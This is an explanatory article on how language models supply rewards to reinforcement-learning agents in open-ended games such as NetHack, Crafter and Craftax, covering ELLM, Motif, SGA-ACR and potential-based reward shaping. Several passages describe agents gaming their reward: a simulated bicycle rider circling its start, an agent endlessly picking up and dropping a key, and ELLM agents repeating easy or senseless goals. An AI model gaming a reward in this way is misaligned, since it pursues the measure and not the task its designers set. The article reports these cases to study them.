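# Language models as a source of reward in open-ended games they never play

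## How an agent learns from reward, and how a language model can supply it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that rates the result, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that earns higher rewards. In a simple arcade game, the score can serve as the reward. Open-ended games such as NetHack and Minecraft are long and varied, with many possible aims, and their points are rare or measure the wrong thing. An agent can play them for millions of steps without any sign that it has done something useful. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to supply a better reward using language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text, including guides and forum posts about these games. Without playing the game itself, the language model reads descriptions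 of what happens in it and judges them, and the researchers turn these judgements into the reward from which the agent learns.

### The key and the door

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an agent that has to open a locked door. When the agent first finds a key, it doesn't know that keys have anything to do with doors. A person would pick the key up at once, but the agent has to discover the connection by playing.

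At every step the game shows the agent an observation, such as a picture of the room, a line of text or a list of what it carries. The observation usually leaves out part of the game's state, such as what lies behind the door. The agent then chooses an action, such as stepping left, picking something up or turning the key in the lock. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. The game then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The rules by which an action changes the state, which often involve chance, are the game's dynamics. Suppose the reward is 1 for opening the door and 0 for everything else. Researchers call this an extrinsic reward because it comes from the game or the task itself.

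The agent is looking for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, that is, the highest average value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ (gamma) is a discount factor a little below 1, which makes late rewards count for less than early ones. With γ = 0.99, a door that opens 40 steps from now is worth about 0.67 today. At 200 steps it is worth 0.13, and at 1,000 steps about 0.00004. The value function gives the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the agent can expect from a state under a given policy. Standing at the door with the key in hand has a high value, and standing empty-handed in a far corner has a low one.

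The reward in this example is sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. A new agent acts more or less at random, so it must find the key, pick it up, carry it to the door and unlock the door by accident before it has anything to learn from. Getting to that first success is the problem of exploration. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* has a similar key in its first room. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random agent reaches this key once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the room once every few million. That is slow but workable for one room. When a task needs a long chain of such accidents, their small probabilities multiply, and acting at random is no longer workable.

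Suppose the agent opens the door after 300 actions. Picking up the key mattered, while bumping into the wall and circling the table did not, but the reward arrives only at the end and does not show which actions helped. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit is called credit assignment. The agent does this statistically by comparing many runs, and it needs more runs when the gap between an action and its reward is longer.

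A designer who knows the game can shorten the gap by rewarding progress. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) offered a Minecraft navigation task in two versions. One gave 100 points on arrival and nothing before, while the other, a dense version, gave a reward at every tick based on the change in distance to the goal. The dense version works because someone knew the distance and knew it mattered. This approach does not scale well. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a research platform with thousands of Minecraft tasks, supplied dense rewards for only a small subset of them because writing good ones by hand took too much work.

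### Paying for novelty

An alternative is to reward the agent for something that requires no knowledge of the game. An intrinsic reward is an additional reward that does not come from the task. The agent learns from the sum r = e + i, where e is the extrinsic reward and i is the intrinsic one. The most common choice for i is a novelty bonus, which is high in unfamiliar situations and falls as they become familiar. In a tiny game, the designer can count visits and give a bonus of, for example, 1/√n when the agent enters a state for the nth time. In a large game, almost every screen is new in some detail, so the counts are useless.

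Random Network Distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, replaces counting with a prediction error. It uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and converts each observation into a meaningless list of numbers. The second is trained to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has met. Its error is small where the agent has been often, because it has trained on many similar observations, and large in a new kind of place. The agent receives this error as its bonus, which is computed without any built-in knowledge of keys or doors.

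Random Network Distillation uses a frozen random network as its target because such a network always gives the same output for the same input, so its output can be learned. Earlier methods instead rewarded the agent for failing to predict what would happen next, and such an agent can get stuck in front of anything truly random, like a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. Burda and colleagues compared the two kinds of bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent that sought surprising outcomes ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because a random element in the controls made each crossing unpredictable, and it averaged 400 points. The agent with Random Network Distillation averaged 8,152. The same learning algorithm without any bonus averaged 2,497, and an average human player scored 4,753.

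Yet the method failed when the agent had to save keys for later. The first level of the game has six doors and four keys, each key works once, and the last room lies behind two doors. To finish the level, the agent must therefore walk past two easy doors and save its keys. Opening the easy doors brings an immediate reward. Saving the keys brings a reward much later, and the novelty it adds is too small to make up the difference. Someone who had read a walkthrough would have known to save the keys, but the agent found this plan only rarely. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus handles the consequences of short-term decisions but not decisions that the agent must coordinate over long periods.

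### When an added reward changes the goal

With any extra reward, the agent may also learn to pursue that reward instead of the task. In a well-known case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, collecting reward on each stretch that took it toward the goal.

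A year later Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved which additions are safe. Choose any function Φ (phi), a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The best policy for the new reward is then also the best policy for the old one, and the reverse holds as well. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is harmless too. Any other addition can make a worse policy come out on top, unless the designer can assume something more about the game's dynamics.

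The key and door example shows the difference numerically. The game has three states: no key, key in hand, and door open, which ends the game. Without the key, the agent can only pick it up. With the key, it can open the door for a reward of 10 or drop the key again. The discount factor γ is 0.9. One designer adds a bonus of 3 for every pick-up. Another uses a potential of 3 for holding the key and 0 for the other two states.

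| | Game's reward only | Plus 3 per pick-up | Plus the potential term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Drop the key | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Open the door | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Return from picking up, then opening | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Return from picking up and dropping forever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, the agent does best by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key and never opening the door. Its return is then 3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.66 × 3 and so on, which adds up to 15.8, more than the 12 it gets for finishing. With the potential, dropping the key exactly cancels the reward for picking it up, since 2.7 + 0.9 × (−3) = 0. Opening the door is again the best plan, with its original return of 9.

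The same cancellation happens along any route. The agent gains the potential of each state on entering it and loses it on leaving, at matching discounts, so only the potential of the starting state remains. Every policy's return from a state s shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the ranking of policies does not change. Klassen (2016) points out in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this holds for all policies, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

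A potential that is the same everywhere is safe but not useful, because it gives the agent no guidance about where to go. The ideal potential, as Klassen also notes, would be the value function of the best policy, because it already accounts for the future rewards that the agent would otherwise have to discover. Nobody has that function in advance, but a rough guess at it can help. Müller and Kudenko (2025) add that the benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the size of the external rewards, and that shifting the whole potential by a constant can increase that benefit.

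Rewards from language models usually do not take the form the theorem requires. Klissarov and colleagues liken theirs to a value function because it rewards events that tend to lead to progress, such as a door opening. But they add it directly to the game's reward, so the theorem does not guarantee that the combined reward still favours the original task.

### NetHack, Crafter and Minecraft

NetHack, released in 1987, displays its dungeon as text characters. The player must descend through more than 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor and escape with it. The game generates most of the dungeon afresh each time, so memorising a route doesn't help, and a player whose character dies must start again in a new dungeon. There are more than 450 kinds of item and 580 kinds of monster, which interact in many ways. For instance, Medusa's gaze kills instantly, but a player can cover the character's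 eyes with a towel or use a mirror to reflect the gaze back at her. Few people work out these interactions alone. Players have written a large wiki and many guides, which explain how things behave but don't give step-by-step directions, because the dungeons are random. A language model may have read all this advice, but it still wouldn't know where the stairs are in a particular dungeon.

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game NetHack into a testbed for agents. The agent receives the map, the character's statistics, the inventory and the game's message line, and chooses among up to 93 actions. On about 10 to 20 percent of screens, according to Klissarov and colleagues, the message line contains a short sentence about what has just happened, such as "The door opens." This sentence can serve as a caption, a short text that the language model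 reads in place of the screen.

The environment has several tasks, each with its own extrinsic reward: reaching the staircase, collecting gold, finding a character called the Oracle between the fifth and ninth levels, or raising the in-game score. In the early game, the score depends mostly on killing monsters and going down. Küttler and colleagues trained their agents for 1 billion steps per run. Their best character on the score task, a monk, averaged 748 points and reached about the fifth level. They recommended the score as a stand-in for progress but acknowledged that experts can win the game while deliberately keeping their score low. For this reason, BALROG, a benchmark in which language models play games, drops the score from its version of the *NetHack Learning Environment*. It instead uses records of human games to estimate how often players who reach a given dungeon level or experience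 level go on to win.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a small two-dimensional survival game with a new random world in every episode. The game has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond, and many of them depend on earlier ones. The agent receives 1 point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, plus or minus a tenth of a point for health gained or lost.

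Minecraft, the game that inspired Crafter, is three-dimensional and much larger. Players dig and build in random worlds, with no set storyline and no built-in reward. Researchers usually test agents on obtaining a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025).

Novelty bonuses did poorly in the first two of these games. Küttler and colleagues tried Random Network Distillation as the only reward in NetHack, and their agents made no significant progress through the dungeon, even when it was the same dungeon every time. Added to the game's own reward, the bonus raised the monk's success at reaching the staircase from 77 to 91 percent, but it lowered the wizard's from 80 to 67 percent and did not help agents find the Oracle. In Crafter, Hafner scored agents after 1 million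 steps on how many of the 22 achievements they unlocked and how often. An agent with the novelty bonus alone scored 2.0 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for random play and 50.5 percent for human experts. This is probably because an agent in a randomly generated world is always somewhere new, as Küttler and colleagues say of NetHack, so the bonus can't distinguish useful discoveries from irrelevant ones.

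Better learning from play is a possible alternative to knowledge from text. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer, an agent that learns to predict the game from its own experience. Every Dreamer agent its developers trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human data. A language model's advice therefore needs to offer some advantage over this alternative.

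### What "without interaction" means

The language model in these methods reads and judges, but it does not choose the agent's actions or learn from their results. This is all that "without interaction" means, and it applies only to the language model. The agent still plays the game, often for billions of steps, and learns by playing what each button does and how to survive a fight.

In *Motif*, the recorded observations that the language model reads came from earlier agents that had played NetHack for their own training, so the method as a whole depends on a good deal of contact with the game. A language model that rewrites its reward after reading a report of the agent's failures is a borderline case, because it is in a sense learning from outcomes even though it never plays the game.

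The argument for this division of labour is that judging is often easier than doing. A language model that plays needs the entire game put into words. It also needs grounding, which means connecting what it knows in words to the observations, actions and consequences of that particular game. A model that only judges needs much less, since it can prefer "The door opens." to a message about bumping into a wall without knowing where the door is or which command opened it.

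Researchers have drawn rewards from such models in several forms:

- Suggested goals: the language model proposes things worth doing, and the agent earns reward when a description of what it has just done resembles one of them.
- Preferences: the language model reads two captions and answers which shows more progress (the first, the second or neither), and a small network, the reward model, learns to turn such answers into a number.
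- Direct scores: the language model rates a situation, or a whole stretch of play, from a description of it.
- Program code: the language model writes a program that computes the reward while the agent plays, as in *Auto MC-Reward* (2023) for Minecraft.
- Similarity between text and image: a model that has learned from pictures or video together with text measures how well the screen matches a written goal, as Fan and colleagues did with narrated Minecraft videos.

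## Crafter: rewarding goals that a language model suggests

The simplest way to get a reward from a language model is to wait until an episode is over, describe it in words and ask whether it went well. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, did this for short games, such as splitting a sum of money. They gave GPT-3 a description of the task, a few examples of the behaviour a user wanted and the outcome of the episode, then asked whether the outcome fitted what the user wanted. A small program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. Their longest game was a negotiation of at most 100 steps over books, hats and balls, in which the agent had to learn a style such as "stubborn" or "competitive" from three examples. Agents trained on GPT-3's answers got the style right 80 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for agents trained on the true reward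 and 33 percent for agents whose reward came from a small network trained on the same three examples.

Asking for one verdict per episode doesn't scale to long games, mainly because the verdict doesn't show which actions led to it. In a hard game, nearly all of a beginner's episodes would also earn a "no", so the agent would have almost nothing to learn from. Kwon and colleagues saw a mild form of this. For one negotiating style, the small network output "no" 96 percent of the time. Its answers were about as accurate as GPT-3's, but the agent trained on them did much worse than the one trained on GPT-3's. Long episodes also make long prompts, and language models tend to give too much weight to the text near the end.

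### How ELLM pays the agent

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, moved the language model's judgement from the end of the episode to every step. Their method, ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), asks a language model what would be worth doing now and rewards the agent for doing any of it. In Crafter, one step goes as follows:

1. A program called a captioner describes the agent's situation in words. It lists the objects in view, the inventory and any problem such as hunger.
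2. The language model, OpenAI's Codex, receives this caption with a list of possible verbs and the question "What do you do?" It replies with a few goals, such as "drink water" and "attack cow".
3. The program deletes any goal that the agent has already achieved in this episode.
4. The agent acts, and a second captioner describes the action, for instance as "drink water".
5. SentenceBERT, a smaller language model, converts this caption and each goal into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts of similar meaning. The agent earns a reward if the caption is close enough to one of the goals.

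Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a caption c and a goal g, with E(c) and E(g) as their vectors, it is

sim(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

and the reward for a step with remaining goals g₁ to gₖ is

r = max sim(c, gᵢ) if this maximum exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise.

Identical texts have a similarity of 1. Du and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 with a less precise captioner and describe it as lower, so the threshold in the main experiments was above 0.5. If the agent drinks while "drink water" is on the list, it gets a reward of 1, and that goal then gives no reward until the next episode. Without this rule, the agent learned to repeat a small set of easy goals, much like the agent that keeps picking up and dropping its key.

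ELLM supplied the agent's only reward during this training. The aim was for the agent to learn useful behaviours before it was given any task, so there was no task reward for ELLM's reward to conflict with.

### What the agent learned in Crafter

Du and colleagues changed Crafter before testing ELLM. In the original game, one action does whatever suits the object in front of the player, such as drinking from water or attacking a zombie. They replaced it with combinations of a verb and a noun, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and allowed nonsensical attempts such as drinking a tree. This made exploration harder, but common sense can solve this kind of problem. They also made the game easier in two ways, by strengthening the agent's attacks and by reducing the wood needed for a crafting table from two pieces to one. Undoing those two changes did not alter the ranking of the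 methods.

After training, the ELLM agent unlocked about 6 of the 22 achievements per episode. Agents rewarded for novelty alone, including one with Random Network Distillation, stayed below 3. Two other agents had hand-coded rewards. One was rewarded once per episode for each goal that the verbs and nouns could express, including nonsensical ones, and it also stayed below 3. The other was rewarded in the same way but only for sensible goals, and it reached 9. Limiting rewards to sensible goals therefore added at least 6 achievements, and Codex's suggestions provided about half of that gain.

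The learned behaviour also helped with later tasks. Du and colleagues trained a new agent on each task and let the old one choose half of its exploratory actions. With this arrangement, ELLM was the only method with some success on all the tasks they tried. Continuing to train the old agent on a new task worked less well, as the agent often forgot what it knew, including how to move around.

### Senseless, impossible and missing goals

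About a third of the goals that Codex suggested were bad in some way. Du and colleagues sorted the suggestions, and the rewards that the agent actually collected, into four groups:

| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation | make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
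| Senseless | mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in Crafter | place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

Impossible goals did little harm because the agent could never get a reward for them. Senseless goals did more harm because the program counted a goal as achieved when the agent tried the action in front of the right object. Almost a third of the agent's rewards came from such attempts.

Codex's most damaging mistake was never suggesting that the player make a wood pickaxe. A player needs one to mine stone and coal, and needs stone to make the better tools that give access to iron and diamonds. Ten of the other 21 achievements require the wood pickaxe. An agent that learns only from suggested goals can still make one by accident, but it gets no reward for doing so. Leaving out a goal like this can keep the agent from reaching half the achievements, which is worse than the effort wasted on a bad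 suggestion.

It is also unclear how much of the useful advice came from Codex. The prompt included two worked examples to show the format, which contained seven goals, such as "chop tree" and "drink water". The agent earned rewards for ten kinds of good goal, and six of these were in the examples. Du and colleagues tried another prompt with only two example goals, and the agent did as well as before. But this prompt also gave detailed instructions on what makes a good suggestion. The share of good suggestions fell to 34.1 percent, and the share of impossible ones rose to 24.5 percent. With this prompt, 54.8 percent of the agent's rewards were for senseless goals and only 44.4 percent for good ones, so an agent can apparently learn even from a fairly poor list.

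ELLM also depends on its captioners, which read the game's internal state and so describe the screen without mistakes. When Du and colleagues instead trained a captioner on images and human descriptions, performance dropped but remained fairly good. The new captioner missed 11 percent of achievements on average. It missed every case of "chop grass" because people had described the result, collecting a sapling, rather than the action. It also led to rewards for things the agent hadn't done, often when two achievements shared a word such as "wood".

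Querying the language model at every step of a 5-million-step run would also have taken about 27 hours, at 0.02 seconds per query, and cost thousands of dollars. Du and colleagues avoided this by storing the answers and reusing them whenever the same caption came up. That works in Crafter, where a caption is a short list drawn from a few dozen words, but it would save much less in a game with richer descriptions.

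In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had the language model write a reusable function that selects goals from the current state. In their first version, the goals had little visible effect during the first 2 million steps, and the agent was slow to reach deep achievements such as collecting a diamond. They then had the language model rank the goals and block actions that didn't fit them. Because the model can be wrong about which actions fit, they made the block strongest 40 percent of the way through training and removed it for the last fifth.

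### Correcting the plan with the game's own rules

Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with infeasible goals by giving the language model the game's rules. Before training, they gave a large model, DeepSeek-V3, the text of the Crafter paper and part of the game's source code, and it generated a graph of 22 subgoals and their prerequisites. For example, a wood sword requires both wood and a table, while either a wood sword or a stone sword is enough to prepare for a zombie. The graph matched the game's actual rules.

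During training, the method, called SGA-ACR, uses a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in three roles. As the actor, the model proposes three plans of three subgoals each. As the critic, it checks every subgoal against the graph and the agent's inventory and ranks the plans. If the critic finds a problem with the best plan, the model rewrites that plan as the refiner. The process repeats every 100 steps, or sooner if the agent finishes its plan. The agent receives the plan as part of its input and earns a bonus of 0.2 the first time it completes each subgoal in the plan. A simple program detects completion from changes in the observation, so the method needs no similarity threshold.

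In one example from Fan, Teng and colleagues, the actor proposed collecting iron and then making an iron pickaxe and an iron sword. The critic objected that the agent had no wood and had not placed a furnace, and the refiner revised the plan to place a furnace before collecting iron. But the checking is not reliable. In another example, the critic called fighting a zombie infeasible because the agent had no sword, yet noted in the same sentence that the agent was carrying one.

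The results use Crafter's standard score, which averages the success rates of the 22 achievements on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, going from 0 to 1 percent on one achievement counts as much as going from 49 to 99 percent, so rare achievements matter a great deal. These are the scores after 1 million steps:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| SGA-ACR | 17.6 |
| SGA-ACR without the bonus | 16.1 |
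| SGA-ACR with the bonus at every repetition | 15.5 |
| PPO, the same kind of agent without a language model | 14.9 |
| SGA-ACR without the critic | 13.9 |
| SGA-ACR without information about the game | 13.1 |

SGA-ACR scored 2.7 points higher than a comparable agent without a language model, and it was the only method tested that made iron tools within 1 million steps. But when the language model had to plan from its general knowledge alone, the agent did slightly worse than with no language model. The differences between neighbouring rows are small compared with the variation between runs, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. Still, rewarding every repetition seems to have worked no better than giving no bonus, which fits the result of removing ELLM's rule on repeated goals.

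SGA-ACR's advantage also depends on the measure. Dreamer, which has no language model either, scored only 14.5 but earned more of the game's own reward than SGA-ACR, 11.7 points per episode against 11.1. SGA-ACR reached a score of 29.6 after 5 million steps, but Fan, Teng and colleagues give no result for PPO or Dreamer after that many steps.

Unlike ELLM, SGA-ACR uses Crafter's written rules and a record of how often the agent has completed each subgoal that appeared in its plans. The language model is given this record when it makes new plans, so its advice changes with the agent's results. SGA-ACR is therefore a borderline case of learning "without interaction". The record seems to matter less than the rules, since removing it lowered the score only to 16.8.

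Bad advice also does less damage if its influence fades. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) filters out suggestions in which the language model has low confidence. The remaining suggestions change the agent's estimate of how good its actions were, by an amount that shrinks to zero over training. By the end, the agent learns only from the game's reward, so an error that passes the filter should not distort the final policy. However, fading does not help when the language model fails to make a useful suggestion.

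### Choosing what to practise in Craftax

In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) instead used the language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, only to help decide which goals the agent should practise. They wrote 256 goals for Craftax, a larger, nine-floor game in the style of Crafter. The goals range from holding one piece of wood to reaching the final floor, and a program checks each one exactly and gives a reward of 1 for success. The language model gives all its answers before the agent's training begins. Its prompt explains the game's rules at length, including the crafting recipes, so it doesn't need prior knowledge of them.

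One of the two things Gemini estimates is how useful each goal is. The researchers ask it five times, with the goals in different orders, whether getting better at goal s would help the agent with goal t. The share of "yes" answers is the strength of the link from s to t. The usefulness D(m) of a goal m is the sum of its strongest links to other unsolved goals, weighted by how much those goals matter. Each link in a chain also multiplies the value by 0.3. Suppose only holding 64 pieces of wood matters, and all five answers link 32 pieces to 64. Holding 32 pieces then has a usefulness of 0.3, and a goal that helps only by way of the 32 pieces has at most 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

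To estimate feasibility, they ask Gemini which one to three other goals the agent should already manage before practising goal m. The feasibility of m is the agent's average success rate on those goals, measured in the game. If Gemini names only "32 pieces of wood" as preparation for 64, and the agent achieves that in 40 percent of attempts, the feasibility of 64 pieces is 0.4. Gemini can also judge a goal feasible from the start.

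Most of the practice time, 80 percent, goes to goals in proportion to

√|progress(m)| × (w(m) + D(m))

where progress(m) is the recent change in the agent's success rate on goal m, w(m) is the importance of that goal, and both terms in the bracket are first rescaled to comparable size. Another 10 percent follows feasibility, for goals on which the agent still almost always fails, and the last 10 percent is spread evenly. Because the formula multiplies usefulness by measured progress, a goal that sounds useful but can't be learned yet gets little of the main practice time. ELLM had no such safeguard.

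The researchers first picked one target at a time and compared this method with the same scheme without Gemini, which relied on measured progress alone. These are the average success rates after about 1.5 billion steps:

| Target | With Gemini's estimates | Progress alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the Dungeon, the first floor below the surface | 44% | 2% |
| Hold 64 pieces of wood | 17% | 0% |
| Place a furnace | 79% | 0% |

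On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended at a similar level, but the method with Gemini reached it sooner. An agent that practised only the target ended with no success on any of the four. For the wood target, the method with Gemini practised smaller amounts first and moved on to 64 once it could reach those reliably.

Part of this gap comes from the setup. When only the target counts, the method without Gemini has no basis for ranking the preparatory goals. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with half of the importance spread over the other goals, and that method still failed on wood and the furnace. Most of the benefit came from the usefulness estimates, since no version without them succeeded on either of those targets. Shuffling the goals in the usefulness graph kept some of the benefit, but in the successful runs on the Dungeon and the furnace,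 the shuffled graph happened to put more weight on a real prerequisite. The researchers also dropped two other targets, seeing an orc soldier and obtaining a stone sword, because no method had learned them in a trial run, so the four remaining targets are not a random sample.

When all 256 goals counted equally, Gemini's estimates made learning somewhat faster early on, but both methods reached similar success rates by the end. Measured progress was apparently enough to find most of the same goals, only more slowly. The advantage lasted when the agent could use behaviour learned for one goal while pursuing another. Average success was then 31.3 percent with Gemini and 25.5 percent without it, and the agent achieved 41.3 percent of the goals at least occasionally, compared with 31.6 percent. Good advice about the order of practice probably helps such an agent more because it can reuse each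 skill directly in later goals.

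## NetHack: turning a language model's preferences into a reward

Storing the language model's answers, as ELLM does, would save little time in NetHack, where the messages vary far more than Crafter's captions and agents need billions of steps. At ELLM's 0.02 seconds per query, one query per step for 2 billion steps would take about 460 days. Motif, which Klissarov and colleagues developed for NetHack, therefore queries the language model only before the agent starts to learn. The language model compares pairs of game messages, and a reward model trained on its answers supplies the agent's intrinsic reward.

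### Comparing two messages

Klissarov and colleagues started with about 10 million observations from earlier agents' games. They drew 500,000 random pairs and gave the messages in each pair to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. They did not give it the map or the character's health.

The prompt instructs Llama to judge NetHack play honestly. Llama must first summarize its knowledge of the game and the game's goal, then analyze both messages, and finally choose the first, the second or neither. The prompt also includes one hint, to prefer agents that raise their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. A program searches the reply for the choice. If it finds none, it prompts Llama once more, and it drops the pair if that also fails. Llama gave a usable answer about 90 percent of the time. When the two messages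 are identical, as in 5 to 10 percent of pairs, the program records "neither" without prompting Llama.

One comparison paired a blank message with "It's solid stone.", which appears when the character bumps into rock. Llama answered "neither" because both messages were equally unhelpful. Without that option, it would have had to pick one arbitrarily, which would have added noise.

In another comparison, Llama chose "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." over the message about solid stone. Its explanation was that a staircase offers a way deeper into the dungeon and that the helmet could help in fights. The choice is sensible, but the first reason is wrong, because a staircase up leads back towards the surface. Motif keeps only the choice, so a mistake like this affects the reward only if it changes the choice.

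The comparisons take a lot of computing, but they only need to be made once. Klissarov and colleagues estimate about 72 GPU hours per 100,000 pairs, which comes to roughly 360 GPU hours for the full set. They expect that 100,000 pairs would roughly reproduce most of their results.

They could also have asked Llama to rate each message on its own. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that break long tasks into parts, argues for comparisons instead, because a language model's direct verdict may detect success reliably but often lacks the nuance to rank one state among all the alternatives. This makes sense in principle, but comparisons brought no significant gain on NetHack when Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, trained some agents on them and others on simple labels of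 "helpful" or "unhelpful". They suspect this is because their agents only reached the early game, where the range of messages is small. Finer distinctions might matter more later on, for instance between finding a few coins and finding a rare artifact.

### Turning choices into numbers

The agent needs a number for each message, while Llama only provides choices. Motif connects the two with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to the power r allows r to be any number, positive or negative:

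P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the value that the reward model gives to message A. The second form shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the two values, and is one half when they are equal.

Suppose the reward model currently gives "The door opens." a value of 1 and "It's solid stone." a value of −1. The difference is 2, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 0.88, that Llama will prefer the door message. Training then compares this prediction with Llama's actual answer using the cross-entropy loss, a measure of error. If Llama chose a message, the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of that choice. If Llama answered "neither", the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible choices.

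| Llama's answer | Loss | Effect on the two values |
|---|---|---|
| "The door opens." | 0.13 | pushes them apart with strength 0.12 |
| "It's solid stone." | 2.13 | pushes them together with strength 0.88 |
| Neither | 1.13 | pushes them together with strength 0.38 |

The strength of each push is the gap between the prediction and the answer, so an answer changes the values more when the model gave it a low probability. If Llama chose the door in 88 percent of such comparisons and the stone in 12 percent, the pushes would balance and the difference would stay at 2. Many simple choices can therefore produce graded values. Much of the gradation probably comes from the random pairing, which compares a common message with many others.

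*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had already used this method with human judges, who watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. A tie also counted as half a vote for each. The formula applied to the sum of the rewards over each clip, so the model had to learn which moments had made people prefer a clip. Motif compares single messages, which ties each judgement to one moment, but Llama isn't shown what came before or after the message.

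The reward model is a small neural network that reads a message letter by letter and outputs one number. Klissarov and colleagues trained it on 80 percent of the pairs and used the rest to check when the model stopped improving. Because it reads letters, it can score a message that Llama never judged, such as one about killing an unfamiliar monster. It replaces Llama for the rest of the process, and the scores it gives stay fixed while the agent learns.

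### From a message's value to a reward

The reward model's values can't go to the agent directly. Adding 5 to every value would leave all the probabilities unchanged, because the differences would be the same, but the agent would then earn a large reward for bumping into walls. Klissarov and colleagues therefore subtract the average value and divide by the standard deviation. They then turn the value r(m) of a message m into a reward as follows:

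r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

The threshold ε (epsilon) is the median of the reward model's values, so the lower half of those values gives no reward. N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, including this time.

Suppose the values in the example are still 1 and −1 after this rescaling, and the threshold is 0. Bumping into stone then earns nothing. Opening a door earns 1 the first time, 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. However often the message appears, its total reward in the episode stays below 1.21. ELLM solved the same problem by rewarding each goal only once per episode. Motif still gives a little reward for repeats, and it doesn't need a list of goals.

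The count applies to the exact wording of a message. Picking up 3 gold pieces produces a different message from picking up 4, so each earns its full reward the first time, as do killing a newt and killing a gecko. The formula therefore rewards variety, even when messages differ only in a number or name.

The threshold protects the agent from unreliable judgements but also discards some useful information. "You collapse under your load." and a message about kicking the character's kitten are among the messages with the lowest values. The threshold removes any penalty for these events, so the agent can learn to avoid them only if they reduce its later rewards, for instance because the character dies sooner.

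The agent learns from a weighted sum of the two rewards:

r = α₁ r_int + α₂ r_ext

where r_ext is the extrinsic reward and α₁ and α₂ are fixed weights. The learning algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how far the policy can change in one update. The agent itself sees more than the reward model does: it reads the messages, the character's statistics and the part of the map around it. Klissarov and colleagues trained it for 2 billion steps.

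Both weights were 0.1 for the task of raising NetHack's score. The other tasks give 50 points for reaching a goal and nothing before that, and their extrinsic weight was 10. Reaching the goal therefore added 500 to the sum, while a new message with a value of 1 added 0.1. Until the agent first reached the goal, its only reward came from messages.

### Beating the score without seeing it

Klissarov and colleagues ran each of their main experiments 10 times, changing only the random seed. On the score task, the agent trained on Motif's reward alone ended with a higher score than the agent trained on the score itself. Combining the two rewards produced the highest score and the fastest learning. Adding Random Network Distillation's novelty bonus to the score reward brought little or no benefit.

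The agent trained only on Motif's reward scored higher than the agent trained on the score itself, and their behaviour suggests why. The agent rewarded for score hurried down the stairs, since each new dungeon level earned points and often held gold, and it met monsters too strong for its experience. The agent with Motif's reward alone survived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience levels. An agent given both rewards went down better prepared for fights. It died sooner than the agent with Motif's reward alone, but it collected more gold and more points.

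Combining the two rewards worked best when their weights were about equal. As the weight on the score grew, the results fell towards those of the agent that learned from the score alone.

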